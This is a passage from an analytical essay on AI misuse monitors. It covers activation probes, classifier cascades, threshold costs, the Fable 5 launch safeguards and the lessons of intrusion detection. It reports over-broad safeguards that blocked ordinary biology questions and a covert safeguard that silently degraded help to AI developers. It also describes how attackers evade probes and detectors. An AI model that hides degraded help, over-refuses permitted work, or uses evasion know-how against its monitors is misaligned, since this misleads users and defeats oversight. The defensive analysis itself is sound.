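The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. Setting the threshold on WildChat doesn't control for this, because most WildChat users aren't asking about advanced chemistry. Two monitors that each refuse 0.1% of general conversations can still differ greatly in how often they refuse a toxicologist's harmless questions.

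### Why cyber misuse looks harder

One likely reason for the gap between the 1.4% and 42% miss rates is that attackers' cyber requests resemble defenders' requests, while few people have an ordinary reason to ask how to make a nerve agent. The Gemini results fit this explanation, because the prompted language models also made many errors. Flash missed a fifth of the rewritten attacks and flagged a seventh of the harmless security questions.

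But the two studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the subject. Anthropic's probe used activations from every layer and could use the model's reply, which often makes a disguised request obvious, whereas the Gemini probes used one layer and only the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, while Kramár and colleagues used prompts of nearly a million tokens. The attacks came from people in one study and mostly from automated methods or synthetic data in the other.

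The thresholds don't explain the difference. The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts, compared with Anthropic's 0.1%, and this looser threshold should have helped it catch more attacks. The claim that probes match text classifiers does depend on which classifiers they are compared with. Anthropic compared its probe with classifiers trained for the task, while Kramár and colleagues compared theirs with general models given a written prompt. They tried eight other prompts, which traded false alarms against misses without reducing both, but a fine-tuned Flash might have beaten their probes by more.

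### How a cascade divides the work

A cascade uses the probe's score to decide which cases need a second check. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, a lower one t₀ and an upper one t₁:

- score at or below t₀: treat the prompt as harmless
- score between t₀ and t₁: let the language model decide
- score at or above t₁: flag the prompt

Suppose 60% of attacks score above t₁, 35% fall between the thresholds and 5% score below t₀. If the second check catches 90% of the attacks it receives, the cascade's TPR is 60% + 0.9 × 35%, or 91.5%. A perfect second check would raise this only to 95%, because it never receives the attacks below t₀. Suppose also that 0.01% of harmless exchanges score above t₁ and 5% fall between the thresholds, and that the second check wrongly flags 1% of the ones in between. The FPR is then 0.01% + 0.05%, or 0.06%, and a sixth of the false alarms come from the probe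 alone.

To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with the language model classifying every case. They then assign cases to the probe from both ends of its score range, where it is most confident. At each step, they choose the end that adds less error per language-model call saved. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is right on some cases the language model gets wrong. Total error is lowest when the language model still classifies the uncertain cases in the middle.

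With the selected probe and Flash, this cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone. The exact saving is unclear because the share of cases sent to Flash is about 8% in the main results but about 3% in an appendix, for what it describes as the same setting. Kramár and colleagues also report beating Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, which would suggest a share of about 2% if the cases sent to Flash were of average length, though that could be a different setting. They drew the cost curve by plotting results on test data at different thresholds, and most of the error bars overlap. A probe can probably replace most of the language-model calls without losing accuracy on these tests, but the results don't establish that the cascade is more accurate than Flash.

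A cascade's cost is easy to estimate. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues write it as

cost = C₁ + f · C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of running each stage on one exchange, and f is the share of harmless exchanges that reach the second stage. Attacks are too rare to affect the total. With a probe, C₁ is close to zero, so the cost is almost entirely f · C₂. In their 2025 tests, a probe in front of the largest classifier cut its cost by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of accuracy.

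Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' cascade flags an exchange only if both a probe and a larger classifier score it as harmful. At some settings, the cascade was slightly more accurate than the largest classifier alone. The probe can improve accuracy by screening out harmless exchanges that the larger classifier would have flagged, as long as it screens out few real attacks. The researchers warn that this benefit might disappear if an attacker finds inputs that the probe reliably scores as safe, because the larger classifier would never receive them.

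McKenzie and colleagues chose the doubtful cases differently. They ranked all the test conversations by the probe's score, sent those closest to the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores. Using one fine-tuned classifier on only the most uncertain 40% of cases, and the probe alone on the rest, worked as well as using the classifier on all of them. Adding the probe did not improve the best language model's peak accuracy.

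The median score can divide high-stakes conversations from the rest in these tests because half of the conversations were high-stakes. In live traffic with one attack per 100,000 exchanges, exchanges near the median are ordinary, and running the second check on them would be wasteful. A cascade for rare misuse has to send the highest-scoring few percent to the second check, as Anthropic's does.

Some studies of the first stage assume a perfect second check. Kale and Vishwanath did so in a simulation of prompt injection where 1% of the material an agent read contained an attack. With their improved probe, the cascade stopped a median of 95% of successful attacks in applications the probe had seen during training, compared with 79% for the standard probe with about as many checks. Most of the gain came from a better classifier, which raised the share stopped to 91% with the standard training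 data. These are upper limits because any real second check would miss some of the attacks it received.

Anthropic's production system keeps the probe's opinion after escalation. Cunningham and colleagues combine the logits of the probe and the second classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

With weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, scores of +4 from the probe and −6 from the classifier give a weighted average of 2.2 − 2.7, or −0.5. If the threshold were zero, chosen here for illustration, the exchange would pass. If the probe had given +6, the average would be +0.6 and the system would stop the reply despite the classifier's strongly negative score. Averaging helps because the probe and the classifier make partly different mistakes. In Kramár and colleagues' design, by contrast, the language model's decision on a doubtful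 case is final.

On the fixed red-team exchanges, a cascade of this kind outperformed the Haiku classifier alone with a hundredth of the computation. By the compute formula, it would have sent only about 1% of exchanges to the second check. Anthropic chose a more cautious setting for live use.

### A month of live traffic

In Anthropic's shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a second stage, and the combined score flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or about 1 in 110 escalated exchanges. Blocking on the probe alone at this threshold would have interrupted about 55,000 exchanges per million, compared with 500 for the combined score.

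Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues' own table of four systems shows a much smaller drop than the almost 90% this comparison suggests.

| System | Computation, relative to last generation | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
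| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last-generation system refuses 0.073% of traffic here. It is a newer implementation of the older design, with thresholds calibrated to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe system refuses about a third less than the last-generation system, but about a third more than the exchange classifier and nearly 40% more than the cascade of text classifiers. If these figures are comparable, over 90% of the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% happened before Anthropic added probes. They may not be fully comparable, because the mix of traffic could have changed between measurements.

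With probes, Anthropic got a refusal rate slightly above its lowest while using much less compute. In a million exchanges, the probe system would refuse 140 more than the cascade of text classifiers, and nearly all of those would probably be harmless. The probe system also had the fewest serious breaches per attempt in red-teaming, but that advantage is uncertain because it rests on a single breach in the final system.

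The compute formula reproduces the saving almost exactly. If running the Haiku classifier on one exchange takes 1 unit of computation, the cascade of text classifiers takes about 0.43 units per exchange, with 0.33 for the first stage and 0.10 for the roughly 10% of traffic it sends on. A probe takes almost no computation and sends on 5.5% of traffic, so the new design takes about 0.055 units. The ratio is 7.9, the same as the ratio of 27.8% to 3.5% in the table. If the probe had sent on 10% of traffic like the text classifier, the saving would have been 4.3-fold, and the amount of computation saved would have been only about 12% smaller.

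### Deployments since then

The most detailed accuracy figures from a later deployment are OpenAI's for GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. The table gives the true positive rate (TPR) of the topic filters and the reasoning model combined.

| | Checking prompts | Checking replies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

These rates come from deliberately difficult test cases. Some were borderline conversations from real traffic, some came from OpenAI's investigators, and some were synthetic. The true-positive rate on more obvious misuse is probably higher. The figures also cover the whole system, so they don't show how many misses the probes caused. Without matching false-positive rates, they can't be compared with Anthropic's results.

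These results support the idea that cyber misuse is harder to recognise. One developer used the same design in both domains, and the miss rate was 19.4% for cybersecurity against 5.2% for biology. The cybersecurity test cases might have been harder, but the pattern of misses also differs. Assuming that the overall figure counts a case as caught if either check flags it, the prompt check caught about half of the biology cases that the reply check missed, but only about one in 25 of the cybersecurity cases. If the two checks had made independent errors, together they would have caught about 95% of the cybersecurity cases. A second check of the same conversation adds little when it is hard to tell whether the work is legitimate, because the prompt and the reply can both be consistent with an honest purpose.

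Anthropic has responded to the same difficulty by accepting more false positives. For Claude Fable 5, it widened what it calls the safety margin of its cyber classifiers, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. In the system card for the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but says the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. The 0.05% flag rate was measured on Sonnet 4.5 with a system for weapons questions, so it is a poor guide to how often cyber safeguards interrupt users of these newer models.

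## What do false alarms and misses cost at deployment scale?

At a billion exchanges a day, a flag rate of 0.05% means 500,000 daily flags. That is far too many for people to read, so most flags have to trigger an automatic response, and the main harm from a false alarm is whatever that response does to an honest user. The harm from misses is harder to estimate. Most misses probably do none, and when one does, the victims are usually people who had no say in where the developer set the threshold.

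### What a flag can trigger

| Response | Cost when the flag is wrong | Who bears most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A lost answer or an interrupted task | The user |
| Fallback to a weaker model | A worse answer | The user |
| Logging | Less privacy | The user, and the developer if customers object |
| Human review | Several minutes of work, and a stranger reads the exchange | The developer and the user |
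| Restriction or ban | Loss of the service, at least until an appeal succeeds | The user |

The harm a flag does can vary widely with how someone uses the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, the company's apps send a flagged request to the most recent Opus model (Opus 4.8 at the time) and notify the user. Software that calls the model directly gets a refusal with a coded reason, unless its developers have set up a fallback. An app user may lose very little by getting Opus 4.8's answer, but a program that isn't built to handle refusals can stop halfway through a long job. An unsigned outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, got errors instead of fallbacks when it ran Fable 5 through a command-line tool, and warns that one such error can halt a job shared between several AI agents.

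Fallback also limits what a correct flag achieves. The attacker can still use Opus 4.8, subject to that model's own safeguards, so the flag prevents only the extra harm that the stronger model would have made possible. ExploitBench, a test of how far a model gets towards exploiting known browser flaws, gives some idea of the difference. Anthropic reports that the model behind Fable 5 reached 78% of the available milestones without safeguards, and Opus 4.8 reached 40%. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at this test, but only after 27 turns on average, and the user had the stronger model's help until then.

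Logging affects all users, including those who are never flagged. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so that it could find attacks spread over many requests and identify false positives. It promised to use the data only for safety, record every time an employee looked at it, and delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that this policy harms its relations with customers.

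### Half a million flags a day

The same statement describes Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". If 200 million people each had five exchanges a day, that would be a billion a day. Many people with access to a model rarely use it, so this is a guess about a large service and not an estimate for Fable 5.

At five minutes each, 500,000 flags take about 41,700 hours to review, or one eight-hour shift for about 5,200 people. Reviewing that many every day, with staff who each work five days a week, would take about 7,300 people.

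If one exchange in 100,000 is an attack and the monitor catches 90% of them, about 9,000 of those flags are real. Each reviewer would read 96 cases a day and see fewer than two attacks. The likely result is what security teams call alert fatigue, in which people who see mostly false alarms stop taking alarms seriously. Axelsson's evidence suggests that most operators stop trusting a device once half its alarms are false, and here 98% would be. It is hard to say how many real attacks tired reviewers would dismiss, but if they dismissed 30% of those they saw, the share of attacks stopped would fall from 90% to 63%. A monitor that caught only 70% of attacks would do better if its reviewers stayed alert. Developers could measure the problem by mixing known attacks into the queue and counting how many the reviewers miss.

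Reviewing a random 1% of flags would take only 52 people. The sample would give a good estimate of precision, but it would contain about 90 of the 9,000 attacks, so reviewing it would do little to stop attackers.

Appeals are another way to save reviewers' time. Anthropic's 398,000 ban appeals in the first half of 2026 come to about 2,200 a day, which 23 people could handle at five minutes per appeal. But appeals move much of the work to wrongly banned users, who have to write in and wait for an answer, and those who give up and use another product are never counted as errors.

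### What is a missed attack worth?

The precision needed to justify acting on a flag depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, as Ulvila and Gaffney showed. The same comparison can set the threshold. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed attack cost C. With a base rate π, the average cost per exchange is:

cost = C · π · (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) · FPR

Lowering the threshold reduces the first term and increases the second. It is worth doing as long as

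(increase in TPR) / (increase in FPR) > (1 − π) / (π · C)

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. A typical curve is steep at strict thresholds and flattens as the threshold falls, so the best threshold is where the two sides are equal.

Suppose a looser threshold raises the TPR from 90% to 95% and the FPR from 0.05% to 0.5%. In a billion exchanges that include 10,000 attacks, the monitor would catch 500 more attacks and produce about 4.5 million more false alarms, or 9,000 for each extra attack caught. The looser threshold is better if a miss does more than 9,000 times as much harm as a false alarm.

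This rule also reveals the value of C behind a threshold that someone has already chosen. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds of their Gemini probes by giving the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5. They explain that attacks are very rare and that they want almost never to flag an ordinary prompt. A ratio of ten to one sounds as if they consider a false alarm worse than a miss, but the weights apply to rates, and there are vastly more ordinary exchanges than attacks. Matching the weights to the cost formula gives:

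(1 − π) / (π · C) = 10, so C = (1 − π) / (10π)

| Base rate | False alarms that equal one missed attack |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 100,000 |

If 1 in 100,000 exchanges is an attack, then under these weights one missed attack counts as much as roughly 10,000 false alarms. A monitor with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.05% would miss 1,000 attacks in a billion exchanges. Those misses would count as much as ten million false alarms, 20 times as many as the monitor would raise.

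If a false alarm wastes a minute of someone's time, worth perhaps 50 cents, then setting C to 10,000 implies that a missed attack costs $5,000. That is far too low for a miss that gives real help with a biological weapon, but C depends on the average miss, and many missed attacks get nothing useful from the model. Many people who do get something useful never act on it. If one miss in 100,000 led to a billion dollars of damage, the average miss would cost $10,000, and C should be 20,000. Nobody knows that probability to within a factor of ten, and the base rate is about as uncertain, so I'd use the rule to check what a proposed threshold implies rather than to calculate the right one.

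C is measured in units of the harm from one false alarm, so it also depends on the response to a flag. If a wrongful ban is 1,000 times as bad as a two-second pause for a second check, a ban needs up to 1,000 times the precision to be justified. Developers therefore need a separate threshold for each response.

### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic faced these choices in public in June 2026. It offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Fable 5, the version for everyone else, was the same underlying model with extra safeguards.

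Fable 5's cyber safeguard reads activations. Anthropic states that a probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and that the two results together determine whether to block. For biology, chemistry and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training on its outputs), Anthropic describes the classifiers only as separate AI systems, so it is unclear whether they use activations. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a news item about outside evaluations, says flagged prompts never reach Fable 5. That can't be literally true of the cyber safeguard, because Fable 5 has to process a prompt before a probe can read the resulting activations.

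Anthropic deliberately made the safeguards broad, and most requests about biology or chemistry went to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic acknowledged that many users found them too broad.

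Anthropic defends its broad biology classifier by estimating that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Someone whose biology question fell back to Opus 4.8 would have been using that model anyway during the delay, so the false alarm left them little worse off, apart from the annoyance. This is a good argument for launching with a broad classifier, but it gets weaker the longer the classifier stays broad.

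### Why 5% of sessions is not 100 times 0.05%

The 5% figure is a share of sessions, while the 0.05% that Anthropic measured for its weapons classifiers on Sonnet 4.5 is a share of exchanges, so the first is not necessarily a hundred times worse. A session counts as affected if any of its exchanges triggers a safeguard, so long sessions are more likely to be affected. The table shows what share of exchanges would have to trigger a safeguard for 5% of sessions to be affected, assuming that flags are independent and all sessions are the same length.

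| Exchanges per session | Share of exchanges flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% |

The two figures would describe the same flag rate if sessions were 100 exchanges long. Long sessions are common in coding, where an agent may take hundreds of steps. But flags cluster within sessions. If 5% of sessions were about biology and half the exchanges in each of them triggered the classifier, 2.5% of all exchanges would be flagged, however long the sessions were. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing the length of sessions and the number of flags in each.

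Fable 5's safeguards covered much more than the older weapons classifiers, so they probably interrupted people more often, but these two numbers don't measure the difference.

### Visible and hidden safeguards

Another of Fable 5's safeguards operated without notifying users. It covered work on developing frontier language models, such as building the systems used to train them. Willison (2026) quotes the original wording, under which Fable 5 would become less effective on such requests, through changes to the prompt, its activations or some of its weights, rather than switch to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

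The share of traffic affected at those organisations could have been much higher than the low average. If nearly all of the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they used the model about as much as others did, nearly a third of their traffic would have received deliberately weakened help. AI developers probably use the model more than most, which would make the share smaller.

Researchers objected within hours. Goldman reports criticism from open-model developers, a former White House adviser, former Anthropic employees, and safety researchers who usually side with the company. Anthropic apologised the next day for making "the wrong tradeoff". It changed the safeguard to a visible fallback to Opus and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

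Attackers who see a visible block know that an attempt has failed, so they can change it and try again. A quietly weakened answer may instead waste days of their time, but it may also waste days of an honest user's time. With a fallback notice, the user can rephrase the question, use another model or complain. Without one, they may conclude from a bad answer that their idea doesn't work, or build on the answer. The developer also misses the complaints that would have revealed its false alarms. I think the secrecy was a mistake for this reason alone, especially for a new classifier whose error rate in live use was still unknown.

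A switch to another model can be easy to miss even when it is visible. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded fallbacks in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so outside evaluators had to search the logs to find out which answers attributed to Fable 5 had come from Opus 4.8.

### The June directive

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

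The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is Anthropic's own account of a dispute in which it had a great deal at stake. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so there is no equally detailed account from the other side.

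If Anthropic is right, the miss did almost no direct harm, but Fable 5 was offline until July 1 as a result. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that dozens of cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that the order would slow down people who fix software flaws before criminals can use them. As an example of what defenders stood to lose, Stokel-Walker cites Mozilla, which used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and then fixed them. That example supports the letter's case for Mythos 5 better than for Fable 5, whose safeguards are meant to block the most advanced work of this kind.

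The government let some US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish how much more often. Even an increase of 0.01 percentage points would mean 25,000 more false alarms a day if 250 million daily exchanges were about code.

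The new classifier looks unjustified if we count only the harm it prevents. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same code, stopping Fable 5 from writing it prevents almost no harm, and even a few thousand false alarms are too many. The classifier makes sense only if C includes the risk of losing the whole model again. Such pressure can be useful, because developers may set C too low when they hear from blocked users every day but rarely from the victims of missed attacks. In this case, though, the pressure followed a miss that seems to have been nearly harmless, and the response also burdened people writing ordinary code.

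### Who gets the false alarms

An average of 5% of sessions could mean that every user gets a fallback in one session out of 20, or that one user in 20 gets one in every session. The evidence from Fable 5 is closer to the second pattern.

In the unsigned test in June, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 received the same 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark. Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

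| Subject | Questions that Fable 5's safeguards blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The rates are rough because each subject had only 15 questions. The true rate could be as low as about 82% for high-school biology and as high as about 18% for computer security, but the difference between subjects is still far too large to be chance.

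Anthropic had set the classifier to block almost all biology, so most of these blocks were not classifier mistakes. The system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. By that definition, a fallback triggered by a virologist's harmless research is not a false positive if Anthropic meant to block virology. A developer can therefore report a lower false-positive rate without blocking fewer honest scientists.

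Anthropic's August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mainly helping people who asked about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, along with doctors and nurses. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Professional biology researchers and drug developers had the most to gain from a stronger model, but Anthropic concedes that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for their work.

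Anthropic intends Fable 5 to help security professionals with secure coding, log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart to see how it works. It intends to block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems), exploit writing, and bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for finding flaws. It also blocks a large fraction of lower-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, so that little of the riskier work gets through. The 15 exam questions in the outside test don't measure how much of this work is blocked, because they covered textbook knowledge, which Anthropic means to allow.

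In the Gemini study, too, the selected probe flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary prompts. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on the security questions a small weight of 2 because they considered an occasional one acceptable. The weight affected only the final score, not the threshold, because the validation data they used to set the threshold contained no such questions. A developer who wants to protect security workers from false alarms has to include their questions when choosing the threshold.

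Frequent false alarms may also make honest users look like attackers. A security worker whose request is blocked will probably reword it and try again, as someone searching for a jailbreak would. Each retry can add another flag to the account.

### Verified access

A more accurate classifier can't fully solve this, because a penetration tester and a criminal can send the same words. According to Anthropic, the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The exchange often doesn't contain that information, so developers have started to collect it separately.

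Anthropic now runs two such schemes, the Cyber Verification Program for security teams and the Life Sciences Verification Program for life scientists. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic directed people whose dual-use work was blocked to use Opus 4.8 instead, with access through the cyber programme. That programme has since expanded, and *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a later restricted model, lists that model, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as open to applications from security teams.

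The cost rule shows why vetting helps. Suppose that attacks are ten times rarer among vetted users. The right side of the inequality, (1 − π) / (π · C), is then about ten times as large, so the best threshold is higher and honest users get fewer false alarms. A false alarm also does more harm when it interrupts a professional's main work, which raises the best threshold further. But a vetted expert who turns to crime, or a thief using the expert's account, could do more damage than an average attacker. If C also rises tenfold, the threshold should stay where it was.

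Vetting also lets the developer remove one safeguard and keep the others. For its first biology partners, Anthropic planned to lift Fable 5's biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. A virologist has no obvious need to write exploits, so the remaining safeguards hardly hinder that user and still limit what someone who stole the account could do with it.

The burden then falls on people who can't get verified. Established companies and laboratories can show who they are and what they work on more easily than a student, a freelance bug hunter or a small laboratory abroad, and Anthropic planned to start its biology programme with only a small number of researchers. Verification also takes up the developer's staff time, but staff can check each applicant once instead of reviewing every flag. If 20,000 security workers each got one false alarm a day, and each flag took five minutes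 to review, the reviews would occupy about 208 people every working day. The same team could vet all 20,000 workers in 24 working days, spending two hours on each.

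## What does the history of intrusion detection show about evasion?

Security researchers have repeatedly built detectors that caught known attacks, and other researchers have then got attacks past them. Defenders still use detectors but no longer expect any single one to keep working. They update their detectors often, combine several, and try to make evasion take more effort than it is worth. A probe has an advantage over most earlier monitors because it reads the computation that produces the harmful reply. But attackers can reword a request endlessly, and it is often harder to tell whether an exchange is harmful than whether someone broke into a computer.

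### Where to watch and what to look for

A network intrusion detection system inspects the traffic between computers. One sensor can cover a whole office, but it has to infer what each computer will do with the traffic it receives. A host system runs on the computer it protects and uses records of what happens there, such as which programs run and which files they open.

Either kind can look for known attacks or for unusual behaviour. Signature matching compares activity with patterns from earlier attacks, so it tends to miss new ones. Anomaly detection starts from a model of normal activity and flags departures from it. Dorothy Denning set out this approach in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She hypothesised that someone exploiting a system has to use it abnormally, so the system's records should reveal the break-in. This approach could catch new attacks, but it also flags honest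 users who do something unusual.

A probe trained on labelled attacks is closer to signature matching, although it can recognise attacks that share no wording with its training examples. MTK, which flags prompts unlike harmless ones, is closer to anomaly detection.

### What researchers got past

In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) argued that network traffic does not contain enough information to show what is happening on the computers that receive it. They tested attacks that exploit this limitation against four of the most popular commercial intrusion detection systems, and every system was vulnerable to every attack. They also pointed out that these systems "fail open", meaning that traffic keeps flowing if an attacker disables them.

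A monitor on the host has a much better view, but an intruder who takes over the computer may be able to tamper with the monitor. To avoid this trade-off, Garfinkel and Rosenblum ran the protected system inside a virtual machine and put the monitor outside it, where it could still inspect the system's internal state (*A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, 2003).

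A monitor can observe an attack accurately and still fail to detect it. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) studied a host monitor that learns which short sequences of system calls (requests from a program to the operating system) occur in normal use. They modified an existing attack so that it had a similarly harmful effect but contained no sequence the monitor would count as unusual, so even the strictest threshold would have missed it. The evidence is narrow because they tested one attack on one program and did not run it against a live protected machine. They concluded that the risk was real but that they could not say how large it was.

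Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why network operators rarely used machine learning to find intrusions, despite years of research. They blamed the serious consequences of errors, the variety of normal traffic, the shortage of training data, and the difficulty of turning a report of unusual traffic into something an operator can act on. The low base rate of intrusions, which Axelsson's argument addresses, makes the problem of errors worse. Sommer and Paxson also argued that machine learning is better at finding activity similar to its training examples than at finding something new.

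Probes avoid some of these problems. Developers can generate labelled examples and use a cascade to resolve many doubtful cases without an operator. This may be part of why they have put probes into commercial use so quickly. The variety of normal traffic still causes false alarms, such as those on chemistry and security questions.

### Spam filtering as a game

Early spam filters worked well until spammers learned to fool them. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The paper distinguishes this from concept drift, the ordinary tendency of data to change over time, because the adversary changes the data in response to the classifier. Improving the classifier therefore also changes the attack.

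The adversary in the model disguises a message only if

cost of the cheapest disguise that works < gain from getting through

An attacker's costs include damage to the message, since a spammer gains nothing from an email altered so heavily that it no longer sells the product. A filter can therefore succeed even if it can be fooled, as long as fooling it costs more than the attack is worth. In experiments on spam, a filter designed around the adversary's best response did much better than an ordinary one. But Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew the other's costs, and they mostly studied a single move by each side.

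Their rule treats each message separately, while real attackers reuse a disguise that works. Let finding it cost K, let it work n times before defenders block it, let each use lose w in quality, and let each success be worth v. The attack pays if

K/n + w < v

If an attacker spends $1,000 searching for a disguise that works 10,000 times, the search adds 10 cents to each use. If defenders block the disguise after 100 uses, the search adds $10 to each. The cost of finding a universal jailbreak is also spread over all its uses.

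### How fast detectors age

Malware research has the best records of how detectors age, because researchers can date samples and test an old detector on newer ones. The first Windows result in the table comes from a 2015 experiment described in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020), with the FPR held at 0.1%. The second comes from *Trident* (2026), in which Saul, Chia and colleagues trained a model on the contents of program files. They report F1, which combines precision and the true-positive rate. The miss rate in the table is an estimate from F1 that assumes false alarms stayed rare. The Android results come from *LAMDA* (2025), by Haque, Hossain and colleagues.

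| Detector | Attacks missed at first | Attacks missed later |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, 2015 experiment | 4.8% | 32.3% of later malware |
| Windows, trained on data up to September 2019 | about 5% | about 17% after a year |
| Android, trained on 2013–2014 | 1.7% | 50.5% in 2016–2017, 64.1% in 2018–2025 |
| Android, older dataset, trained on 2012 | 22.4% in 2013 | 47.7% in 2014, 45.0% in 2015–2018 |

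The third row is for the best of four types of classifier, and even its miss rate varied by more than 20 percentage points around the average. Its false positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3% over the same period, so a defender who looked only at false alarms would have thought the detector was improving.

How quickly detectors age depends on the data. *ADAPT* (2025) found only mild ageing on BODMAS, the Windows collection that Saul and colleagues used, and more on Android data. On one Android dataset, three detectors designed to adapt to new data performed fairly steadily for two years, and then one declined sharply. Steady performance over two years is therefore weak evidence about performance in the third year.

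These figures mostly do not measure evasion of the detectors in the table. Malware authors had no reason to work around experimental classifiers that nobody was using. Some of the change came from ordinary software development, and some from malware authors evading commercial products that may use similar features. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) attributes most of the decline in its own tests to changes in the malware, not in the harmless programs. A detector in wide use could become outdated faster than these did, because attackers would have a reason to study it.

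Splitting the data at random can also hide ageing altogether, because the training set then includes malware from the same period and families as the test set. *TESSERACT* (2024) warns that this inflates the results. It also describes studies whose harmless and malicious programs came from different periods, so a classifier could learn to tell old software from new. A probe trained on old chat logs and recent jailbreaks could learn the same shortcut.

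No comparable year-by-year record exists for probes. Developers have to retrain them for each new model, and GPT-6 Astra followed GPT-5.6 Sol by only about two months, so a probe may not be in use long enough to become outdated as the Android detectors did. But a new probe trained on last year's attacks may still miss newer ones, and a jailbreak can spread online in a day.

### What defenders kept

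Frequent updates are the most obvious remedy. In the tests by Saul and colleagues, monthly updates reduced the file-based model's average miss rate over the year from 6.4% to 4.2%. The main obstacle is the cost of labelling new examples. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) tried to reduce this cost with a group of classifiers that detected when their performance might be slipping and retrained without human help.

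Updates also have to be fast. By March 2011, Facebook's defences against spam and phishing checked 25 billion actions a day. *Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes a cycle in which attackers strike, defenders detect and block the attack, and attackers change it. Defenders aim to shorten the time an attack works and lengthen the time attackers need to recover. Stein and his co-authors would rather have an FPR of 2% today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than 1% tomorrow, when it has reached 100,000. In the notation above, a quick but rough response reduces n.

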